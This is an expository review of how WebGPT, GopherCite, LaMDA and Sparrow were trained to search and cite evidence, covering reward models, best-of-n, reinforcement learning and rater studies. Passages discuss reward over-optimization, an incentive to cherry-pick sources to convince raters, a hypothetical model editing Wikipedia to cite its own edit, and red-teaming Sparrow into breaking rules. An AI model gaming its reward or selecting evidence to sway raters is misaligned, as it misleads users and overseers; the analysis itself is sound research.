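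The questions came from a public forum, so the model could have found ready-made answers online. To limit this, the browser removes all links to Reddit and Quora and blocks any page that shares a run of ten words with the question or its reference answer.

### Questions with no answer to match

More than 90% of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. One question was how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. A good answer takes a paragraph, and two good answers may share no sentences, so exact match is useless for grading them.

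Researchers had scored long-form answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a human-written reference. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed that this score is a poor measure of answer quality. Repeating the question several times or copying a random answer from the training set could score higher than a RAG system. Their own system scored higher than the human-written answers, but volunteers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14% over one version of the system and by 72% to 17% over another, with the rest ties.

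That system led the public ranking for ELI5, but its answers barely depended on the documents it retrieved. When Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs with random ones, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers showed no clear preference between the two sets of answers. This was partly because at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. Rewarding a model with ROUGE-L would have done little to teach it to search well. Nakano and colleagues say they relied on human comparisons because of the finding that such metrics are not meaningful.

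The volunteers who judged answers in the 2021 experiments found long answers hard to compare and technical claims hard to check. WebGPT's raters could check its answers against the passages it quoted.

### Learning the browser by imitation

GPT-3 could read and summarize a passage, but it had not learned the format of the browser's commands in pretraining. Trial and error would have been a poor way to start, because a model that produces almost no valid commands gets almost no reward to learn from. Nakano and colleagues built a graphical version of the browser for people, with nearly the same information and commands, and recorded contractors using it to answer questions. For behavior cloning, they paired each command with the matching text summary of the contractor's screen.

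Fifty-six contractors supplied the demonstrations and comparisons, and the five most active produced about half of the data. The habits WebGPT copied and the preferences that shaped its later training therefore came largely from a few people.

Cloning alone made the browser useful. Nakano and colleagues tested the largest cloned model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Since WebGPT writes paragraphs, they trained a separate copy of GPT-3 on 256 examples to reduce each paragraph to a short answer. These short answers matched the reference answers for 69.5% of questions. A copy of GPT-3 given the same 256 examples but not WebGPT's paragraphs scored 58.7%. The gain was larger on questions that did not overlap with TriviaQA's training set, where WebGPT raised the score from 39.0% to 52.4%. UnitedQA-E, a specialized question-answering system, scored 44.3% on those questions.

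### From comparisons to a score

Because behavior cloning ignores the quality of the answer, Nakano and colleagues also collected comparisons, in which a rater read a question and two answers with their references. In the full procedure, the rater judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked how relevant and well supported each claim was, and compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. Unsupported claims counted most heavily, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question. For most of the project, raters had to complete every part in only a tenth of the comparisons and could give just the overall verdict in the rest.

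Training used only that judgment, reduced to better, worse or equal. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

To build the reward model, they took the cloned model, removed the last layer, which converts its internal state into probabilities for words, and trained it to produce a single number instead. Its input is a question and an answer with references. If it gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

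$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. A single score means nothing, and only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The training method follows *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which defines the error on each comparison as

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

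If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is about 1.31, and training corrects the two scores much more strongly. A tie counts as a 50% preference for each answer. Nakano and colleagues trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

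Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13, which by the formula means that people would prefer the new model's answers to the old one's about 53% of the time. Going from 6,000 to 12,000 demonstrations would have taken roughly another 1,500 hours of work. Doubling the model's parameters raised the score by about 0.09, which corresponds to a preference rate of 52%. Doubling the comparisons made the reward model about 1.8 percentage points more accurate.

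### Two ways to raise the score

Once a reward model exists, a policy can be trained to earn higher scores from it. Nakano and colleagues used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy's probabilities. The reward model scored only the finished answer, and a penalty applied to every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, that the policy wrote:

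$$R = r(q, a) - \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{BC}}(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $r(q,a)$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, $y_t$ is a token and $h_t$ is the text before it. The policy in training is $\pi$, and the cloned model it started from is $\pi_{\text{BC}}$. The sum, averaged over many attempts, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the cloned model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had used the same penalty.

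Nakano and colleagues set $\beta = 0.02$, so a token that the policy makes twice as likely as the cloned model did lowers the reward by about 0.014 points. They stopped training the largest model at a divergence of about 12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when the penalty averaged only about 0.24 points per attempt. Stopping early also helped keep the policy close to the cloned model. The penalty replaced the entropy bonus that Buck and colleagues had needed, because a policy that collapses into one way of answering moves far from the cloned model, which the penalty discourages.

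The other method, *best-of-n* (also called rejection sampling or reranking), requires no further training. The system makes $n$ separate attempts at a question and returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. Nakano and colleagues used 4 attempts with their smallest model, 16 with the middle one and 64 with the largest, so the best version of WebGPT browsed the web 64 times to answer one question. They had found these combinations of model size and $n$ to be efficient for different compute budgets.

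To measure how the benefit grows with $n$, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the answers that the first one chose, because the first model's scores for its own choices are inflated. They reused one set of $N$ answers instead of drawing new samples for every $n$. If the first model sorts these answers from worst to best, the answer at position $i$ ranks highest in a fraction $\binom{i-1}{n-1} / \binom{N}{n}$ of all possible groups of $n$. For example, four answers form six pairs, and the top answer ranks highest in three of them, the next in two, the third in one and the last in none. The second model's predictions agreed well with human preferences up to $n = 64$, although the researchers expected them to become too high at much larger values.

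### How people rated the answers

The table shows how often people preferred the largest model's answers, with ties counted as half. The last column gives the difference in score that would produce each percentage.

| Answers from | Compared with | Preferred | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | Cloned model | 68% | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | Cloned model | 58% | 0.32 |
| Best-of-64 | Human demonstrators | 56% | 0.24 |
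| Best-of-64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% | 0.80 |

Cloning improved by 0.13 with each doubling of the demonstrations. If that trend had continued, matching the gain of 0.75 would have taken nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates people would not be expected to beat them, except perhaps by making fewer random slips. A rough check from the table, assuming that gaps in score add up as they do in the reward model's formula, puts the cloned model about 0.51 points below the demonstrators. Raters would then have preferred its answers to theirs about 37% of the time, and the reinforcement learning model's about 45%. On this estimate, WebGPT beat the demonstrators only with best-of-n.

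According to OpenAI's announcement, WebGPT was about as factually accurate as the demonstrators, so raters probably preferred its answers for other qualities.

For the comparison with Reddit, where answers rarely cite anything, Nakano and colleagues removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, hired new raters and gave them only brief instructions. The researchers still considered the 69% less meaningful than the 56%, because the two kinds of answer differ recognizably in style and many questions on the forum attract only a few careless replies. Users also go there for original explanations in simple language, which the raters had not been told to look for. In an earlier comparison, people had preferred the best system of Krishna and colleagues to the Reddit answers 23% of the time, but that system used far less computation than WebGPT.

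WebGPT did worse on unfamiliar questions, such as those in TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest WebGPT model gave true answers 75% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. When prompted to be cautious, GPT-3 answered 49% of the questions with "I have no comment", which counts as true but not informative, whereas WebGPT nearly always attempted an answer.

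When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself and annoy people, while GPT-3 with an ordinary prompt answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But when asked whether wishing on a dream brings success, WebGPT answered that thought can make wishes come true, and quoted an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues suspected that it made such mistakes because the questions were so different from those in ELI5, and proposed training on deliberately misleading questions.

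### Why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning

Both methods optimized against the same reward model, but best-of-64 gained more than twice as much as reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons. With sixty-four attempts, the model uses more computation on each question and visits many more websites. Because it can't predict what a page will contain, it helps to judge the attempts afterward. Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning has settings that need careful tuning. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by cloned models, with and without best-of-n, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

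That last possibility is *over-optimization*, where the reward model's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. A simple version of the problem arises whenever scores contain random errors. Suppose true quality and the error both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is luck. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore selects partly for lucky errors, which wastes effort but never makes the answers worse.

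Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that quality can actually fall. Measuring this with people would have required a huge number of ratings, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller reward models, and they then optimized policies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. That score rose at first and later declined. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted these formulas:

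$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 samples and correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

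Best-of-n and reinforcement learning move the policy by very different amounts. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.2 nats for 64 attempts. WebGPT's reinforcement learning reached about 12 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, quality typically began to fall at around 10 nats, which best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach. That threshold may not apply to WebGPT's reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by divergence, because reinforcement learning diverges much further for the same improvement. WebGPT's figure also covers a whole browsing session, not one short text.

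In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality than best-of-n did, which is evidence against a general weakness in reinforcement learning. The policy wrote a single response and never searched, so the result makes explanations tied to browsing more plausible for WebGPT, particularly that best-of-n can visit many sites and choose afterwards. Tuning may matter as well. Nakano and colleagues at first saw a much larger gap between reinforcement learning and cloning, and closed much of it just by adjusting how long they trained the cloned model and how randomly it chose its words.

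The KL penalty offers limited protection. In the 2022 experiments, it worked like stopping training early, because true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, with or without a penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this could depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that, in theory, if very large errors in the reward model are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty and still be no more useful than the model it started from.

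Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling brought little improvement over best-of-n alone. Both methods exploit the same reward model, and reinforcement learning makes a policy's attempts more alike, which leaves less to choose from. Reinforcement learning helped only when there was too little computation for many attempts, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of the models they evaluated as WebGPT. Nogueira and colleagues had found a similar limit in 2018, when additional samples from a single query rewriter added almost nothing. DeepMind's GopherCite, published a few months after WebGPT, also did well by reranking.

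### How much of the reward reached the browsing

During reinforcement learning, an attempt could include up to 100 browsing actions and then one answer, with a single score at the end. After each attempt, Nakano and colleagues had the model answer the same question 15 more times from the same quotations, with each answer scored separately. The extra answers roughly halved the number of attempts needed for a given improvement.

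They tried it because they had found that differences in how the model wrote its answer explained slightly more of the variation in score than differences in how it browsed, although browsing took many more steps. The effect of browsing was spread over dozens of actions, so the contribution of any one query or click must have been small and hard to detect.

The 16 answers all drew on the same quotations, so their scores could differ only because of the writing. The extra answers made the signal for writing much clearer but added no new evidence about which searches were good. Nakano and colleagues report the effect of reinforcement learning on the final answers without separating browsing from writing, but this setup suggests that it may have taught the model more about writing than about searching. If so, most of WebGPT's skill at searching came from the demonstrations.

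Best-of-n may also have done so well partly because it avoids the problem of credit assignment, though Nakano and colleagues do not list this reason. It uses the reward model to choose among 64 finished attempts and keeps the chosen one whole, including any useless clicks, so it does not have to identify which actions made the difference.

### Judging an answer by its references

Making the model collect references was central to the design. Nakano and colleagues argue that raters would find it very hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but much easier to judge whether a given set of sources supports it. Clear instructions are also easier to write for judging support, so raters agree more often and each comparison provides more information. Users can also follow up the sources.

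The raters still had to decide what makes a source trustworthy and which claims are too obvious to need a source. Nakano and colleagues wrote detailed guidance on this and did not expect everyone to agree with it, but they saw little sign that the model had learned the finer points. Most of the raters had a degree, but the questions could be about any subject, and *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) notes that the raters were not experts and that each comparison was judged only once.

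Neither the rater's judgment nor the reward model's input covers the search queries or the pages that the model opened but didn't quote. Suppose the model quotes the first convincing page it finds in one attempt. In another, it reads five pages, finds that two of them disagree, and quotes the same passage anyway. If it writes the same answer both times, both attempts get the same score. An answer that mentioned the disagreement might even score lower, if the rater found the confident answer more useful.

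WebGPT's training can reward cherry-picking, and Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. To examine this tendency, they wrote three versions of a question about each of 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. For example, the neutral question was whether carrots help people see in the dark, the skeptical one was whether carrots could really do this, and the third was how many carrots a person should eat to see in the dark. Questions that assumed the false belief seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but with only 60 questions, the researchers called the evidence suggestive. They found no clear effect of wording on how often the model endorsed the belief outright, and the larger models refuted it more often.

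These results do not establish that the reward caused the behavior. A model could learn to go along with a question from pretraining, or from demonstrators who took questions at face value. The reason to expect cherry-picking is more the incentive than what WebGPT did, and that incentive gets stronger as models get better at predicting what raters will find convincing.

A smaller test shows how a reward model can have the same bias as the answers it scores. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from the cloned model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Most took a Western, often American, view, and eight pointed out that there is no standard wedding. The reward model scored one of these eight highest, so best-of-64 would have returned it, but that answer still focused on America, saying that there is no typical American wedding.

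To counter one-sided sourcing, the researchers proposed *debate*, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim so that a person can judge the two sides together. They did not test it with WebGPT. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that citations will eventually not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model could choose sources for their effect on the reader. Its more immediate concern was that citations make answers seem authoritative even when the model has made a basic mistake.

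### Access to the live web

WebGPT used the live web during training as well as afterwards. Nakano and colleagues warn that a model that could fill in forms might edit a Wikipedia article and then quote its own edit as a reliable reference. It could learn to do this without a demonstration. If the model did it once by accident and the answer scored well, reinforcement learning would make it more likely to do it again.

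The browser ruled out this trick, since the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links. OpenAI acknowledged that even following a link can have side effects, but Nakano and colleagues judged the risk very low because WebGPT was far from capable of exploiting them. They argued that as models become more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof that web access is safe, even during training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which are meant to catch a model exploiting its environment early. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that in October 2026 OpenAI ended live internet access in the training of its most advanced models, which now use a stored version of the web.

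## 2022: GopherCite and answers with verified quotes

DeepMind's GopherCite, published in March 2022, sent the user's question to Google rather than learning to search. Its training affected only what it answered and which passage it quoted in support. Menick and colleagues were already developing it when OpenAI released WebGPT, so its training signal was not a response to WebGPT's results. They saw WebGPT's browsing as complementary to their own work, which focused on reading long pages and supporting individual claims.

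GopherCite started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters that stated invented facts as fluently as real ones. *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), compares the two models' answers to a question about how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher listed 1932, 1936 and 1980, although the 1936 Games took place in Germany. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that gives 1932 and 1980. A rater can check the answer against that passage in seconds, which Menick and colleagues give as a main reason for the design. They preferred quotations to links because a link leaves the rater with a whole page to read.

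Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers, gave two longer-term reasons for the work in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. First, he was working towards debate between models, which has to end in facts the human judge can check. Few facts are known to everyone, and quotations give the judge more facts to check. Second, Irving had worked on learning from human preferences in summarization, which he and his colleagues had chosen because a rater seemed to need only the article to judge a summary. But good summaries turned out to draw on outside knowledge, for instance to explain jargon or convert a currency. Answering questions with a search engine let the group study the same methods on whatever people wanted to ask.

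### An answer and its quotation in one string

For each question, the system took up to ten pages from Google. For many short factual questions it restricted the results to Wikipedia, and for ELI5 questions it excluded Reddit. A program cut each page down to a stretch of text around the snippet in Google's results. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page as one continuous string, with special markers between the three parts. With $q$ for the question and $c$ for the retrieved text, the probability of the string splits into two factors:

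$$P(\text{claim}, \text{evidence} \mid q, c) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim}, q, c)$$

The model writes a claim first, then selects a quotation to fit it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee that the model made the claim because of the quotation.

Language models often misquote, so the researchers restricted what the model could write inside a quotation. GopherCite could use any token while writing the claim. After it wrote the marker that opens a quotation, a small program set the probability of every token to zero except those that continued a passage found word for word in the retrieved text. Suppose a page contains the phrase "the Winter Olympics in 1932 and 1980" and nothing else similar. After copying as far as "in", the model can continue with "1932" but not "1936". The same restriction applied to the page title.

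With this procedure, called constrained sampling, no human has to check whether a quotation is genuine. The procedure does not restrict the claim, which could still include 1936. Human raters judged whether the quotation supported the claim.

### Rated samples in place of demonstrations

WebGPT began with human demonstrations, but Menick and colleagues considered these expensive and had Gopher write the first examples. They gave it a prompt with a few worked examples, generated tens of thousands of candidate answers, and paid people to identify the good ones. For ELI5 questions, Gopher wrote only the answer, and a program looked for the best-matching passage on the page. This approach had only recently become practical, because earlier language models rarely produced anything good enough to keep.

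Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quotation, and judged each answer on two points. An answer was *plausible* if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It was *supported* if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet one standard without meeting the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds there, and quoted a page of strawberry facts to that effect. The raters marked this as supported but not plausible. Another question was about a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team. GopherCite correctly answered Castleford, but the quotation mentioned only the team, so the answer was plausible but not supported.

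The raters then chose the answer they preferred. If only one of the two had passed both tests, they were told to choose that one. Otherwise they could favor the more helpful answer, the more fluent one or the one with less to read. They saw the title of the quoted page but not its address, and were not supposed to look anything up. When rating answers drawn from Wikipedia, they were told to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

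Only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons could supply training data. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates passed, and the pool eventually grew to 113. The screening made the ratings more consistent, but it also meant GopherCite learned the researchers' own idea of good evidence.

Supervised training used only answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported. It lasted 60 steps and covered 5,151 different question-answer pairs. By the end, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time, even without constrained sampling. Menick and colleagues stopped early to keep the variety of Gopher's writing, which is useful to a system that picks the best of many attempts.

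### A reward model that reads only the quotation

The 7-billion-parameter reward model was trained to predict the raters' preferences and whether each answer was both supported and plausible, with equal weight on the two tasks. It was given the question, the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match the information the raters had. This meant that a contradiction in the next sentence on the page could not be detected by either the raters or the model.

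Its training set contained 33,242 pairs of answers. Menick and colleagues built 5,817 of them automatically, without human comparison, from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset of claims that people had marked as supported or refuted by passages in Wikipedia. One method turned a claim into a question beginning "Is it true that", paired "yes" with "no" under the same quotation, and used the FEVER label to decide which answer was better. Another method gave both answers the same text but attached a real quotation to one and random sentences to the other. The answer with random sentences was labelled worse in order to penalize irrelevant evidence, a fault that Krishna and colleagues had found in the leading ELI5 system a year earlier. The researchers checked 50 of the automatic labels and agreed with 87%.

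They then trained the model with A2C, the policy gradient method that Yuan and colleagues had used for reading single documents. Each attempt was one string containing an answer and its evidence, and the reward came at the end. The loss combined this objective with a penalty for moving away from the supervised model:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{KL}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{A2C}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

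The researchers deducted a further 2 points for malformed strings, misquotations and very short quotations, because their constrained sampling program was an unfinished prototype. Training ran for 520 steps, with four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. Because an attempt contained no queries or clicks, training avoided WebGPT's credit assignment problem but could not improve the search.

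Menick and colleagues went through the cycle of sampling, rating and training four times for short-answer questions and twice more for ELI5. They collected new ratings on answers from the best current models, so the reward model kept learning from the kind of answer it would score next.

### How often the evidence was good enough

Like WebGPT, GopherCite could use best-of-n to produce its final answer. It wrote each candidate from a single page, taking Google's results in turn. With eight pages and 64 candidates, for example, it wrote eight answers from each page. The reward model's scores therefore determined which source was used as well as which answer, and this was the closest GopherCite came to selecting what to read.

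The table gives the percentage of questions for which most raters judged the answer both supported and plausible. The questions came from Natural Questions (115) and ELI5 (121). The margins are 90% confidence intervals.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
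| Reinforcement learning, best-of-64 | 74.8 ± 6.7 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-16 | – | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Prompted Gopher, passage matched by a program | – | 42.1 ± 7.4 |
| Dataset's own answer and paragraph | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single answer by about 10 points on both datasets. Choosing among many candidate answers raised scores more, by up to 29.6 points for the supervised model on Natural Questions. The resulting score is hard to improve on, because raters accepted the dataset's own answers, shown with paragraphs chosen by human annotators, only 83.5% of the time.

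On Natural Questions, combining both methods scored lower than best-of-64 with the supervised model, although the intervals overlap. Menick and colleagues suggest this happened because reinforcement learning made the candidates more alike and training mostly on ELI5 tuned the model for longer explanations. On ELI5 the combination helped, and the reinforcement learning model scored higher than the supervised model at every number of candidates they tried. But as they drew more candidates from it, raters found its ELI5 answers less plausible. This resembles over-optimization, with the reward model giving higher scores to well-supported answers that did not quite address the question, though the researchers do not describe it that way.

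The researchers reported results for 64 candidates on one set and 16 on the other because those numbers had worked best in their experiments, which probably raises the scores a little. They also removed any Natural Questions question that overlapped with the training data, and kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link. Those ELI5 questions tend to be clearer and have better-documented answers.

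These percentages are not comparable with WebGPT's. WebGPT's raters mainly compared two answers, while GopherCite's main results come from a pass-or-fail judgment of each answer with its quotation. The two studies' comparisons with human answers from Reddit also differed. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9% of the time, against 69% for WebGPT's, but GopherCite's comparison used only human answers that contained links, and it kept the citations on both sides. The studies also used different raters and instructions. Some of GopherCite's raters chose largely on structure, and one wrote that the two answers often contained much the same information in different words.

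### Declining to answer

GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" if the reward model scores even the best candidate answer below a threshold. Operators can adjust this threshold to control what proportion of questions the system attempts, without retraining the model. WebGPT learned from demonstrations to avoid some questions, which gave its developers no such control.

When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the share of its remaining answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to just over 90% on Natural Questions, and from 67% to just over 80% on ELI5. Menick and colleagues also tried thresholds based on the probability the model gave its own answer, but the reward model separated good answers from bad ones better.

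When GopherCite refuses some questions, a higher percentage of its answers are good, but it gives fewer good answers in total. Out of 100 Natural Questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones if it attempts them all. If it attempts 70 and gets 90% right, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so the 30 refusals remove 13 bad answers but also 17 good ones. On ELI5, where more of the answers were bad to begin with, the same number of refusals removes 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a bad answer does than a refusal.

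The threshold filters out only answers that the reward model scores poorly, so a false answer with a convincing quotation can still pass.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues measured this gap with the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers both supported and plausible when they saw each answer with its quotation. They judged only 22.4% of the same answers truthful, and 22.2% both truthful and informative, when they saw each without its quotation, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore judged supported and plausible but not truthful.

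Gopher, without search or quotations, gave answers that were both truthful and informative 21.2% of the time, so GopherCite was hardly better. Gopher's answers were truthful 31.0% of the time, more often than GopherCite's. This is partly because a refusal counts as truthful, and GopherCite, used here without its threshold, nearly always attempted an answer.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a Wikipedia passage about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, in which firemen do this. Both quotations are genuine and on topic. Under the written instructions, an answer that the rater knows to be false does not count as supported, so raters should have rejected both answers. The raters' comments suggest that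 they saw the problem. The training data had not included metaphor, satire or fiction, so the researchers had not noticed that the instructions failed to settle such cases.

Better instructions would not have removed the difficulty, because requiring a quote favors these answers. Nobody publishes a page to explain that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model can't easily support the true answer with a quote, while a rater can accept the slogan as close enough to support for the false one. But journalists have often debunked the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains. When asked what percentage people typically use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" because it could quote one of these articles.

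Sending the question to the search engine unchanged probably worsened GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, although the researchers did not test this. Searching for the exact words of a trick question tends to return pages that repeat the misconception behind it. WebGPT could write its own queries and did better on TruthfulQA, but the two systems differed in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence that the queries made the difference.

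Some true claims have no suitable quotation. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Proving this would take a list of every president's occupations. Another example is that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". GopherCite could also use only one quotation per answer, so it could not build an argument from several sources or show that they disagree. Nor could it judge a source's reliability. Debate might help with some of these problems. An opposing model could quote the studies that failed to replicate a result, and a negative claim could stand if the opponent found no counterexample, but statistical claims would need something stronger.

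In DeepMind's announcement, Menick and colleagues proposed a simpler fix for the Red Bull mistake. The model could ask whether the user wanted the literal truth or the truth within an advertisement. This required a model that could hold a conversation, as DeepMind's next system could.

### LaMDA: learning to query from people

Two months before GopherCite, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) at Google published *LaMDA*, which describes a conversational model with 137 billion parameters, trained to write its own searches and check its replies before sending them. The model first drafts a reply, then enters a research phase in which it can send text to three tools, a search system, a calculator and a translator. The first word of each output determines whether the rest goes to the tools or to the user. The model can run several queries before replying, with a limit of four in the paper's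 example.

In that example, a user asked about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne. The model claimed in its draft that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though her first solo exhibitions took place in the early 1970s, after most of his career. The model searched for the two names together and found nothing to support the claim. It then repeated the query, which in this system returns the next result, and found that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement. In its final reply, it mentioned the flower arrangement, with a link, and left out Miró.

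The model was trained by imitation, as in WebGPT's first stage, without reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers read or took part in conversations and decided which of the model's statements needed checking. They wrote queries, read the results and rewrote the statements to match. The model learned to reproduce these queries and revisions from 40,000 annotated turns of conversation. Thoppilan and colleagues also collected 9,000 turns in which people had marked the model's queries and revisions as correct or incorrect, and used these to train it to rank its own candidates.

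On 784 test turns, known sources could back up 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world. This measure is looser than GopherCite's, because raters asked whether a known source could verify the claim, not whether a displayed quotation proved it. LaMDA included a link in 65% of the replies that needed one. Crowdworkers with similar tools did much better. The LaMDA researchers described collecting human data as expensive, slow and complex, and said their success was limited to simple questions of fact.

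### Sparrow: learning when to search

DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, combined a query-writing model with GopherCite's ratings. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They built it on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. At each turn, Sparrow can reply directly or write a query for Google. If it searches, it receives a fragment of up to 500 characters from one result, which the user sees next to the reply.

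A conversational system also has to learn when not to search, because a question like "How are you?" needs no evidence. Raters saw four possible replies to the same conversation, two written without searching and two with search results, and picked the best. Their choice reflected the quality of the reply, the quality of the query and whether searching had been a good idea. A reward model learned to predict these choices and, as with GopherCite, whether the evidence supported a reply.

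A second reward model estimated the probability that a reply broke a given rule. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. To train the reward model, they asked people to talk Sparrow into breaking one particular rule and then record whether it had. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they judged only whether a conversation was harmful in general (0.37).

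Reinforcement learning again used A2C with a KL penalty. A reply's reward was the sum of its preference score and its average rule score, adjusted for format and length. Each search query counted as a separate attempt and received its own preference score before Google returned any results. This was a kind of step-level reward, but a query's reward did not depend on the quality of the answer it led to.

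In use, Sparrow's best version writes four replies without evidence and four with, using two queries and two results for each. It returns the reply with the highest combined score:

$$R = \sigma(r - \bar{r}) \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar{r}$ is the average preference score, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The formula takes a geometric mean over all the rules, so one violation has a limited effect. Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of following one of the 23 rules and certainly follows the rest. The second factor is then $0.01^{1/23}$, or about 0.82. This reply would still tie with an average reply that breaks no rules if raters would prefer it to an average one 61% of the time.

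Raters found 78% of 220 factual replies that Sparrow gave with evidence both supported and plausible. The 90% interval, using the formula in the GopherCite paper, is about ±4.6 points. Chinchilla with only a prompt scored 61% when it had to search every time, and 71% when its reply was chosen from eight, as Sparrow's was. A supervised version with eight replies reached 76%, so the sample is too small to show that reinforcement learning improved the use of evidence beyond what supervised training achieved.

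Sparrow's decision whether to show evidence matched the raters' view about 90% of the time, although its only training for this was the choice between replies. In 7% of cases, Sparrow gave no evidence when raters had thought it necessary, but in about half of those they changed their minds after reading the reply.

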